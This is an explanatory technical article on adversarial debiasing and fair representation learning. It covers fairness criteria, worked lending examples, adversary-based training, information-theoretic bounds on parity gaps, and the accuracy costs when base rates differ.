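# When Adversarial Debiasing Works: The Conditions for Valid Fair Representation Learning

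## What fair representation learning promises

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that transform data about people to hide which group each person belongs to while still supporting accurate predictions. The groups are defined by a *sensitive attribute* such as sex, race or age. The most common variant, adversarial debiasing, uses one neural network to transform the data and a second, the adversary, to predict the attribute from the result. The first network is trained to make those predictions fail. Researchers have applied such methods to credit files, census records, hospital records and medical scans, hoping that a model cannot treat groups unfairly if it cannot distinguish between them. How far this hope is justified depends on what counts as unfair treatment and on easily overlooked conditions in the data.

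### Why deleting the column is not enough

A neural classifier usually has two parts. The *encoder* turns the input X, such as the columns of a loan application or the pixels of an X-ray, into a list of numbers called the *representation* R. The *prediction head*, often one layer, maps R to a prediction Ŷ of the label Y. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) adjusts both parts together until Ŷ fits the training labels as closely as possible, so R ends up containing whatever information helped with the fit. If the sensitive attribute A helps, R will tend to contain information about A as well.

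Deleting the column that records A fails because other columns stand in for it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes, which in the United States are a strong clue to a person's ethnicity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such traces redundant encodings. Each trace can be weak. In an example from the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan), visiting pinterest.com had only a small correlation with being female, far too small to classify anyone by, but a whole browsing history contains many such correlations, which together make a fairly accurate classifier. If a model trained on the full data relied on A, a model trained without the column will use the redundant encodings instead and learn essentially the same function. Images have no such column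 to delete, yet a model can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina with very high accuracy.

### From prototypes to adversaries

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed a representation that would hide whether someone is a member of the protected group but keep as much other information as possible. Their encoder gave each person a probability of belonging to each of a small set of *prototypes*, which are points in the input space that act like cluster centres. Training minimised a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups in the average probability of each prototype, the error in reconstructing X from the prototypes, and the error in predicting Y.

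In one test, Zemel and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which contains census records of 45,222 people. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the sensitive attribute is sex. On test data, the probability of being assigned to any one prototype differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027. They then reused a representation trained for income to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a linear model on the raw input, and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions was more than 97% smaller.

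Prototypes are a coarse way to describe a person. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced them with a deep encoder and measured the remaining dependence on A by how well an adversary, also a deep network, could predict A from R. They took the idea from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), which aimed for accuracy rather than fairness. Ganin and colleagues wanted a classifier trained on labelled data from one source, such as film reviews, to work on unlabelled data from another, such as book reviews, so their adversary tried to predict the source. A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary passed data forward unchanged but multiplied the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so a single pass of standard training improved the adversary and moved the encoder against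 it. Adversarial debiasing uses the same method, with the adversary predicting a person's group instead of the data's source.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, matched the adversary's objective to the kind of fairness wanted, with one version for equal rates of positive predictions and others for equal error rates. Researchers still use the technique. *FairITR* (2026) builds an adversary into a method for learning treatment rules, which choose one of several treatments for each individual. Researchers also still disagree about whether removing demographic information is enough. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) is subtitled *Removing demographic information can create new bias*.

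### Three criteria, counted on one example

As a running example, suppose a lender scores two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. In group 0, 500 applicants would repay, compared with 200 in group 1. The *base rates*, the shares of each group with a positive label, are therefore π₀ = 0.5 and π₁ = 0.2.

*Demographic parity* holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate:

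P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The difference between the two rates is the *parity gap*. Here is a lender with a gap of zero:

| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would not repay | All approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 360 | 40 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Group 1 | 160 | 240 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.40 |

The approval rates match, but nine in ten of the approved applicants in group 0 would repay and only four in ten in group 1. A lender can therefore satisfy parity while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Hardt and colleagues take up this objection from earlier work, along with a second one, that a perfect predictor can violate parity. If the lender approves exactly the people who would repay, the approval rates are 0.5 and 0.2, a parity gap of 0.3.

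Hardt and colleagues proposed *equalised odds* in its place. The condition compares people who have the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

With y = 1 this equates the true positive rates, and with y = 0 the false positive rates. (A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, equates the rates only for the people with the favourable label.) The perfect predictor always passes. So does this imperfect one:

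| | Approved among those who would repay | True positive rate | Approved among those who would not | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 400 of 500 | 0.80 | 50 of 500 | 0.10 |
| Group 1 | 160 of 200 | 0.80 | 80 of 800 | 0.10 |

This lender approves 450 people in group 0 and 240 in group 1, a parity gap of 0.21. When both groups share the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), a group with base rate π has approval rate TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π), so the gap between the groups is (TPR − FPR)(π₀ − π₁), here 0.7 × 0.3. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about repayment. Equalised odds also inherits any fault in the label Y, so where Y records past injustice, equal error rates measured against it are worth little.

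*Calibration by group* applies to scores and not to yes-or-no decisions. Among people in any one group with score s, a share s must have a positive label:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = a) = s.

| | Applicants with score 0.6 | Of whom would repay | Applicants with score 0.1 | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 800 | 480 | 200 | 20 |
| Group 1 | 200 | 120 | 800 | 80 |

A score of 0.6 means the same thing in both groups, which is what a loan officer or a doctor reading the score needs. But among people who would repay, the average score is 0.58 in group 0 and 0.40 in group 1, so good payers in group 1 look riskier than equally good payers in group 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can be calibrated by group and have equal averages across groups, both among positives and among negatives,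 only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Let m₁ be the average score of people with positive labels and m₀ that of people with negative labels, and suppose both are the same in each group. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal its base rate π, so π = π·m₁ + (1 − π)·m₀, or π(1 − m₁) = (1 − π)m₀. If m₁ is below 1, then π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁). The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If m₁ is 1, then m₀ must be 0 and the score is perfect.

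Removing group information helps with the first two of these criteria but works against calibration. If R has the same distribution in every group (*marginal independence*), so does anything computed from R alone, and every head yields demographic parity. If R has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label (*class-conditional independence*), every head yields equalised odds. Both results require that the head not receive A by another route, such as a separate approval threshold for each group. A calibrated score has to average 0.5 in group 0 and 0.2 in group 1, so no score with the same distribution in both groups can be calibrated by group. Barocas and colleagues note that ordinary training tends to come close to calibration, but only if the model can detect group membership, which debiasing is meant to prevent.

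### What the method is for

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) sorts research on group fairness by what the fair model should achieve. It finds that researchers developed fair representation learning for one aim and have since applied it to two others, with mixed results. "Valid" means something different for each of the three aims.

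The original aim was equal treatment rates. Under this aim, debiasing is valid if the final predictions satisfy the chosen criterion within the user's tolerance. Lost accuracy is an accepted tradeoff, even when the method closes the gap by making predictions worse for some or all groups, which is called *levelling down*.

In medical diagnosis, nobody benefits from a scan reader that misses as many tumours in men as in women only because it has become worse for men. Much of the work in such fields therefore seeks the best possible performance for each group, measured on data from the same distribution as the training data, usually a random split of one dataset. By this standard, debiasing is valid if it gives some group better predictions than ordinary training does, without harming another. Of the two lenders with yes-or-no decisions, the one with equal approval rates makes 180 errors in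 group 0 and 280 in group 1, while the one with equalised odds makes 150 and 120. The first lender fully meets the standard of equal approval rates but serves both groups worse than the second.

When test data come from the same distribution as the training data, they share its biases, and a model can score well by reproducing them. A further aim is therefore to learn from biased data and perform well on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues give the example of classifying skin lesions, with race as the sensitive attribute. They count the data as unbiased if skin pigmentation adds nothing to the prediction once the lesion's features are known. Suppose pigmentation is correlated with the diagnosis in the training images but not in the clinic. A model that relies on pigmentation will then do worse in the clinic than in testing, and a debiased model might not. For this aim, debiasing is valid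 if the debiased model outperforms an ordinarily trained one on unbiased data, regardless of how they compare on the biased test set. Count tables like those above cannot show whether a link between group and label is spurious in this way. Hardt and colleagues proved that different dependency structures, which may call for different judgements of fairness, can produce identical joint statistics of A, Y and Ŷ.

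In all of this, one party can control both the encoder and the prediction head. Zemel and colleagues also envisaged a division of labour in which an impartial party produces the representation and vendors build whatever classifiers they like on top of it. Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells representations to two kinds of vendor. The indifferent vendor wants accuracy and does not care about fairness, while the adversarial vendor tries to discriminate. During training, the prediction head stands in for the indifferent vendor and the adversary stands in for the adversarial one.

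Cerrato and colleagues consider this separation of roles the only advantage still unique to fair representation learning. Someone who controls the final decision can use simpler tools, such as adjusting a finished model's outputs for each group. A holder who gives data away loses that control and so needs a much stronger guarantee. Debiasing is valid for release only if no recipient can recover A from R, and the representation must also stay useful for tasks the holder never saw. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, warned that recipients may succeed where the training adversary failed by using more powerful models.

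## How the adversary works and what it can guarantee

Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder f, the prediction head g and the adversary h together. The adversary's output, h(R), is its estimate of the probability that a person belongs to group 1. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the usual objective:

min over f and g, max over h: CE(g(R), Y) − λ · CE(h(R), A), where R = f(X).

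CE stands for cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that a network assigned to the correct answer. Good predictions make it small, and confident mistakes make it large. The adversary appears only in the second term, which is subtracted, so it maximises the whole expression by minimising its own loss. The encoder minimises the expression by keeping the head's loss small and the adversary's loss large. A larger value of the positive weight λ gives more priority to making A hard to predict and less to predictive accuracy.

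### One training step

In the version by Ganin and colleagues, each step uses a small batch of people and goes as follows.

1. The encoder computes R for each person, the head predicts Y, and the adversary predicts A. This gives two losses, L_Y and L_A.
2. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce L_A, so it becomes slightly better at reading A from the current R. The head does the same for L_Y.
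3. The gradient of L_A, which records how L_A would change with each number in R, passes back towards the encoder. The gradient reversal layer flips its sign.
4. The encoder adds the two gradients and updates each weight θ by the rule θ ← θ − μ(∂L_Y/∂θ − λ ∂L_A/∂θ), where μ is the step size.

Suppose that raising one encoder weight increases L_Y at a rate of 0.3 and L_A at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the bracket equals 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the update lowers the weight, which improves the prediction of Y. With λ = 1, the bracket equals 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the update raises the weight, which worsens the prediction of A but also of Y.

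Edwards and Storkey instead alternate, updating the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next. Both procedures only approximate the objective, which requires the best possible adversary against every encoder. Meeting that requirement would mean training a new adversary to completion before each encoder step. Edwards and Storkey considered this unrealistic and offered no proof that alternation converges.

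### What the adversary sees

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary only the model's output, the predicted probability that Y = 1. They also changed the update rule to remove the component of the gradient of L_Y that lies along the gradient of L_A, so that a step towards better predictions could not also help the adversary. On the Adult census data they aimed for equalised odds, which requires giving the adversary the true label as well. Debiasing changed the false positive rate from 0.025 to 0.065 for women and from 0.092 to 0.070 for men, and reduced overall accuracy from 86.0% to 84.5%.

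An output-only adversary checks one predictor and leaves the representation R unconstrained, so a second head on R could still have a large fairness gap. Madras and colleagues showed that the best adversary of this kind scores exactly the fairness gap of the current predictions, so training against it amounts to adding that gap to the loss as a penalty. An adversary that takes R as input is a stronger test because it can imitate any head. Madras and colleagues also trained representations on health insurance records for one label and reused them for ten others. The output-only adversary did about as well as a direct penalty, while the adversary on R gave the smallest equalised odds gap on seven of the ten tasks. *FairITR* also places its adversary on a hidden layer.

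The method of Madras and colleagues, called LAFTR, minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the head's loss, the error of a decoder that reconstructs X, and the adversary's score. The decoder receives A separately, so R does not have to carry A for the reconstruction to succeed. For demographic parity the adversary's score is

1 − (average error in group 0) − (average error in group 1),

where the error for one person is |h(R) − A|. An adversary that ignores R scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Because each group has its own average, a small group counts as much as a large one. Averaging within each combination of group and label instead gives the version for equalised odds.

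### What the best adversary's loss measures

Consider everyone who has the same representation r, and let p be the share of them in group 1. If the adversary outputs q for these people, its average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Averaged over all values of r, this minimum is the conditional entropy H(A|R), the uncertainty about A that remains once R is known. Without R the uncertainty is H(A), which for two groups of equal size is ln 2, or about 0.693. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

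I(A;R) = H(A) − H(A|R).

The mutual information between the representation R and the group attribute A, measured in nats when logarithms are natural, is zero exactly when R and A are independent. If the best possible adversary has a loss of H(A), the mutual information is zero, so R has the same distribution in every group and every prediction head on R satisfies demographic parity.

Zhang and colleagues proved this for an adversary that sees only Ŷ. If Ŷ depended on A, H(A|Ŷ) would be below H(A), and the best adversary would achieve that lower loss. *RESFL* (2025) applies the argument to R, explicitly assuming that the family of adversaries can express any function and that training finds the best adversary.

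### How large a parity gap remains possible

In practice the best adversary usually keeps some advantage. The unfairness this allows is limited by the *total variation distance* between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Let TV be this distance between the two groups' distributions of the representation R. If a lender approves some values of R and rejects the rest, the parity gap is the difference between the groups' probabilities that R is among the approved values. Because this is a difference in the probability of a single event, it cannot exceed TV.

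Madras and colleagues prove the same bound through the adversary. Take any predictor that approves group 0 more often, and build an adversary that guesses "group 0" for everyone approved and "group 1" for everyone rejected. Its LAFTR score is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) + P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1) − 1,

which equals the predictor's parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high, and its score is TV. Since *balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of each group that a classifier identifies correctly, the result can be written as

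parity gap of any predictor built on R ≤ TV = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

Suppose the best adversary correctly classifies 580 of the 1,000 applicants in each of the lender's groups. Its balanced accuracy is 0.58, which is close to chance but still permits a parity gap of up to 0.16. The lender would reach that gap by approving everyone the adversary assigns to group 0, since this approves 580 people in group 0 and 420 in group 1.

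A limit on mutual information also limits the gap, as Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, established for any downstream classifier. For groups of equal size,

TV ≤ √(2 · I(A;R)).

To see why, let M be the distribution of R in the two groups combined. I(A;R) is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, from each group's distribution to M. Each group lies at a total variation distance of TV/2 from M. By Pinsker's inequality, each KL divergence is at least twice the square of that distance, or TV²/2. Their average, I(A;R), is therefore also at least TV²/2, which rearranges to the bound.

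A leak of 0.02 nats still permits a gap of 0.2. On a training curve, the best adversary's loss would be 0.673, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. This worst case is realistic. If the best adversary can correctly identify only 60% of each group from a single yes-or-no signal, the leak is 0.0201 nats and the distance is 0.2. Most predictors produce smaller gaps than the leak permits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, found that bounds based on mutual information were typically well above the actual gaps.

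Papers often report the adversary's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random member of group 1 a higher score than a random member of group 0. AUROC cannot replace balanced accuracy in the formula, because even for an adversary that ranks people as well as possible, an AUROC of 0.58 is compatible with any distance from about 0.08 to 0.16. An imperfect adversary's AUROC can also miss a large difference between the groups. For example, R could be a single number that lies between −1 and 1 for everyone in group 0, below −1 for half of group 1 and above 1 for the other half. An adversary that uses R itself as its score then has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as if R contained no information about A, yet a lender who approves only applicants with R between −1 and 1 accepts all of group 0 and none of group 1.

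### An adversary weaker than the best

All of these bounds concern the best adversary, but training supplies only the one it happened to find. *PASS*, a method for hiding private attributes, comes with a proof of what follows from the difference. In that proof, *PASS* (2025) shows that

I(A;R) − (H(A) − adversary's loss) = average KL divergence from the true P(A|R) to the adversary's output.

The right side is never negative, so H(A) minus the adversary's loss is a lower bound on the leaked information, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. The encoder can meet its objective either by removing information about A or by storing it in a form that the current adversary cannot decode. If R leaks 0.10 nats and the adversary detects 0.02, the encoder is not penalized for the other 0.08. Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, because any particular adversary's score is at most TV. *Learning Controllable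 Fair Representations* (2018) derives an adversarial estimate that becomes a true upper bound only as the adversary approaches its global optimum.

An adversary performs worse than the best possible adversary when its network is too small, its training is too short, or it has too little data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy stayed near chance throughout training, but an attacker trained afterward could still recover the attribute.

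The premise is easier to meet when one party controls the head. Edwards and Storkey's version of the bound compares the predictor only with adversaries from a chosen family, which must contain the predictor and its opposite. Ganin and colleagues likewise require the adversary's family to include every function the head could compute. If the final head is a linear classifier, the best linear adversary is enough to bound its gap. A data holder who releases R doesn't control which head others will use, so the bound requires the best adversary of any kind.

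### Training that does not settle

Zhang and colleagues proved that if the predictor and adversary both converge, the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, and they acknowledge that most uses of neural networks violate this. They describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and say that poor settings lead to rapid divergence. In their Adult experiment, the first models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the intended equalised odds. It helped to increase the weight given to the adversary with the square root of the step number while shrinking the predictor's steps.

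Training can suffer when the adversary is too strong or too weak relative to the encoder. Edwards and Storkey observed that too good an adversary gives the encoder only weak gradients, while too poor an adversary gives it uninformative ones. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy exceeded about 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, which sometimes improved results. Ganin and colleagues raised λ smoothly from 0 to 1 during training, so that the adversary had little influence on the encoder early on, when it was still noisy.

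The encoder can also improve its objective by making the adversary's predictions wrong without removing group information from the representation. If the encoder moves group 1 to where the adversary predicts group 0, the adversary's loss rises above H(A), but a new classifier could recover the groups by reversing those predictions. The adversary then updates to correct its errors, the encoder moves the groups again, and the cycle can continue without removing that information.

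A large λ can also make training collapse, so that the encoder maps every input to the same R. As Edwards and Storkey point out, a constant R defeats every adversary. Parity then holds exactly, but the head has to give everyone the same prediction.

In a test on Adult in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), adversarial debiasing left a parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.29 ± 0.95 for a direct penalty on the gap. Its accuracy was also slightly lower (81.6% against 82.4%). The paper proposes a rival method, so its adversarial baseline may have had less tuning, but the wide spread between runs fits the other reports of instability. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) treats non-convergence as a legal risk for a retailer and adds a direct penalty on the difference in average prices as a safeguard.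 This penalty covers only the averages, while adversarial training targets the whole distribution of prices.

### Choosing λ

Since λ only sets the penalty for the adversary's success, no value of it guarantees a parity gap below, say, 0.05. Developers have to find a suitable value by trial and error. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) notes that if the weight is too low, the model just minimises its prediction error and the bias remains. On the Adult dataset, Edwards and Storkey found that the parity gap fell roughly linearly as the adversary's relative weight increased, until further increases had little effect.

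Researchers commonly train with several values of the weight λ and compare the results on validation data. Madras and colleagues varied the weight between 0.1 and 4 and plotted the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports trying five values from 0 to 1 and settling on 0.5. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead adapts λ during training. When Luo and colleagues tuned LAFTR and several other methods to meet a parity limit on validation data, the resulting models still often exceeded it on test data.

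### Unequal groups

The bound √(2I) requires groups of equal size. If group 1 makes up a share s of the population, the same proof gives TV ≤ √(I / (2s(1 − s))), which is much weaker when s is small. Mutual information cannot exceed H(A), which shrinks as the smaller group does. When that group is 1% of the population, H(A) is only 0.056 nats, so even a representation that identifies every member leaks at most 0.056 nats. For this reason, *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) prefers bounds based on the adversary's advantage.

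Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation that has only two values. Scaled to 1,000 people, their example is:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| R = 1 | 30 | 20 |

R = 1 for 40% of group 1 and about 3% of group 0, a distance of 0.368. But most people at both values of R belong to group 0, so an adversary that is trained with cross-entropy and predicts the more likely group will always predict group 0. It is right for 95% of people, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which suggests a distance of zero. The mutual information is about 0.032 nats, so the equal-groups formula would limit the distance to 0.25, which is lower than the actual distance. The corrected formula gives a limit of 0.58.

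The adversary's probabilities still contain the signal, since it gives group 1 a probability of 0.03 when R = 0 and 0.40 when R = 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.5 to the group's overall share of 0.05 would recover the full distance. During training, however, the encoder responds to the cross-entropy, to which a small group contributes little. LAFTR avoids this by averaging the loss separately for each group, although Madras and colleagues concede that their loss can be hard to optimise with gradients.

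### A head that sees A

The bounds cover only predictors that use R alone. The encoder can still take A as an input without harm, because the adversary is trained on the encoder's output, and including A can even help. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs were A and a noisy measurement u that averaged one point higher in group 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. After training against an adversary on the model's output, the weights were 0.6 for u and −0.6 for A. The prediction then depended on u − A, which removes group 1's one-point average advantage and has the same distribution in both groups.

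If the head receives A along with R but the adversary receives only R, the guarantee no longer holds. R can be independent of A while the head ignores R and approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Zhao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that A is available during training but not at prediction time. That assumption is not enough if the head receives a stand-in for A, such as a ZIP code that a vendor has joined to the released data.

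## Independence from the group, and its cost when base rates differ

An adversary that sees only R pushes the encoder towards marginal independence. This means that for every set S of possible representations,

P(R ∈ S | A = 0) = P(R ∈ S | A = 1).

If R is independent of the group, every head that receives only R satisfies demographic parity. Suppose a head approves people with representation r with probability g(r), which may be 0 or 1. Its approval rate in each group is the average of g(R) over that group, and the two averages are equal because R has the same distribution in both groups.

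The converse also holds. If every possible head satisfies parity, then for any set S, the head that approves exactly the values in S satisfies it too. A data holder who wants parity from every recipient therefore needs marginal independence, and no weaker condition is enough.

A lender that uses a single cut-off can approve both groups at the same rate even if its scores are not independent of group. Suppose that in group 0, 400 applicants have a score of 0.8 and 600 have a score of 0.3, while in group 1, 400 have a score of 0.35 and 600 have a score of 0.1. These scores can be calibrated, since they average to the base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. A cut-off of 0.32 approves 400 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. But no score occurs in both groups, so the score reveals every applicant's group, and raising the cut-off to 0.5 would approve 400 people in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

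Near-independence limits differences in approval rates better than it limits their ratios. *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (McNamara, 2019) derives the largest difference and the largest ratio that any user of R could produce. The largest difference depends on how much R reveals about A on average, but the largest ratio depends on the single value of R that reveals the most about A. If 10 in 1,000 people in group 1 and 1 in 1,000 in group 0 have a particular value of R, a head that approves only these people has a parity gap of 0.009 but approves group 1 at ten times the rate of group 0.

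### The base-rate bound

Parity forces errors when base rates differ. Let e₀ and e₁ be a predictor's error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under parity

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

a result that *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also credits to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*.

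The proof starts within one group. Let q be the group's approval rate and π its base rate. People whom the predictor rightly approves count towards both, so they cancel in the difference:

π − q = (share wrongly refused) − (share wrongly approved).

The group's error rate e is the sum of the same two shares, so |π − q| ≤ e. Now go from one base rate to the other by way of the two approval rates, using the triangle inequality:

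|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + parity gap + e₁.

Under parity the middle term is zero, which gives the bound. Otherwise the floor falls by the size of the gap:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − parity gap.

The proof does not depend on how the predictor works, so the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that receives A. In the running example, the lower bound is 0.3 under exact parity, 0.2 with a parity gap of 0.1, and zero with a gap of 0.3, which is the gap of a perfect predictor.

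Zhao and Gordon also give a version of this bound for representations. No head on R can have a parity gap above TV, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least |π₀ − π₁| − TV for every head. If TV is 0.16, for example, the lender's two error rates sum to at least 0.14 with any head.

### Who bears the errors

Suppose a lender knows exactly who would repay but must approve the same share q of each group. The best policy is to start with the people who would repay and approve others only if places remain.

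| Common approval rate q | Group 0: good payers refused | Group 1: loans to people who would not repay | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 300 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 150 | 150 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 300 | 0.30 |

When q is between the two base rates, the error rates are 0.5 − q in group 0 and q − 0.2 in group 1. They sum to 0.3, and q determines only how that total is split between the groups. Outside that range the total grows. At q = 0.6, the lender makes 100 bad loans in group 0 and 400 in group 1. Whatever the value of q, at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. Choosing q = 0.35 makes the error rates equal, but only by levelling down, since this lender could have made no errors at all.

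The two kinds of error also differ in who suffers. In group 0 the lender turns away people who would have repaid, while in group 1 it lends to people who will default.

The bound weights both groups equally, regardless of size, but ordinary training minimises the overall error. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, the overall error is 0.27 at q = 0.2 and only 0.03 at q = 0.5. Training would therefore settle near 0.5 and leave all the errors in the smaller group. If the smaller group had the higher base rate instead, the model would wrongly refuse three in ten of its members.

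### The bound on census data

Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, a base-rate difference of 0.197. They trained a network with three hidden layers, first alone and then against an adversary on its last hidden layer, and kept all other settings fixed. The floor in the table below is the base-rate difference minus the measured parity gap.

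| Adversary's weight | Parity gap | Floor on the sum of error rates | Actual sum | Difference between error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.007 | 0.278 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 | 0.112 |

Errors rise as the parity gap falls, as the theory predicts, but the bound explains little of the rise. With a weight of 5, the parity gap shrank by about five-sixths, while the sum of error rates grew by only 0.020. The ordinary network's error was already far above the new lower bound, so it could get close to parity with little added error. Most of the added error fell on women, whose error rate rose from 8.0% to about 9.5%, while men's rose from 19.5% to about 20%.

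Raising the weight from 5 to 50 barely changed the parity gap or the floor, but the sum jumped to 0.360. The jump more likely came from the stronger adversary leading the encoder to discard information about income than from the base rates. Such a loss of accuracy may therefore not be an unavoidable result of parity.

### When independence makes error rates equal

Zhao and Gordon also proved a positive result. Let h₀ and h₁ be the best possible predictors of Y from R in each group, and let n₀ and n₁ be the error rates that even these predictors have, which measure the noise in the labels. For any predictor on R,

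|e₀ − e₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + D,

where D is how often h₀ and h₁ disagree, measured in whichever group makes it smaller. The proof again uses the triangle inequality: a predictor's error rate in a group differs by at most n₀ or n₁ from its rate of disagreement with that group's best predictor, and moving from one group to the other changes the rate of any event by at most TV.

If R is independent of group membership, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of R is zero. If the labels are also noiseless and one rule is best for both groups, the groups' error rates must be equal. Under these conditions, Y is the same function of R in both groups and R has the same distribution in both, so their base rates must be equal too. The theorem's ideal case therefore excludes groups with different base rates, for which parity reduces accuracy.

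Outside the ideal case too, the base rates can differ only through noise, different distributions of R or different best rules, so the right side of the inequality is never smaller than |π₀ − π₁|. For the lender, the theorem cannot guarantee a difference in error rates below 0.3, however well the encoder hides the group. The error rates may still be equal, as they are at q = 0.35, but independence does not ensure it. On Adult, the difference between the error rates hardly changed.

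### The cost in lost information

Error rates depend on where a lender sets the cut-off. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, instead asked how much information about Y an independent representation can keep. They assume that X determines both Y and A, so that any loss comes from the representation and not from poor data. The most that R can keep is

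max I(Y;R) = H(Y) − |π₀ − π₁| · H(A), subject to I(A;R) = 0.

It follows that every head on R has a cross-entropy loss of at least |π₀ − π₁| · H(A), even though a perfect classifier exists on X. For the lender the floor is 0.3 × 0.693, or about 0.208 nats. This representation attains it:

| | R = "yes" | R = "unclear" | R = "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 200 people, all would repay | 300 people, all would repay | 500 people, none would repay |
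| Group 1 | 200 people, all would repay | 300 people, none would repay | 500 people, none would repay |

Each value of R is equally common in both groups, so R is independent of A. Repayment is uncertain only for the 30% of people marked "unclear", half of whom would repay. Approving none, half or all of them gives the three rows of the earlier table.

No independent representation does better. Among the people who share a value r, let p₀ and p₁ be the shares with positive labels in each group. Because R has the same distribution in both groups, the averages of p₀ and p₁ over that distribution must equal the base rates π₀ and π₁. Entropy is concave, so with these averages fixed, the expected loss is smallest when p₀ and p₁ are always 0 or 1. They must then differ for at least a share |π₀ − π₁| of the population. For those people, r and the group together determine the label, so given r the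 label is exactly as uncertain as the group.

The floor is highest when the groups are equal in size. If group 1 were 10% of applicants, H(A) would be 0.325 nats and the floor would be about 0.098. Zhao and colleagues explain this seemingly odd result by noting that a classifier can place its errors on the smaller group, which adds little to the overall error.

They also solve the reverse problem. A representation that keeps everything about Y must leak at least I(A;Y), which is about 0.051 nats for the lender. Choosing at random between two representations achieves any trade-off on the line between their results. This gives a test for whether an encoder is worse than it needs to be. In the noiseless setting, some other representation beats R on accuracy or on leakage without losing on the other whenever

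I(A;R) / I(A;Y) + H(Y|R) / (|π₀ − π₁| · H(A)) > 1.

If an encoder for the lender leaks 0.03 nats of information and leaves 0.15 nats of uncertainty about repayment, its score is about 1.3, so its developers could improve it.

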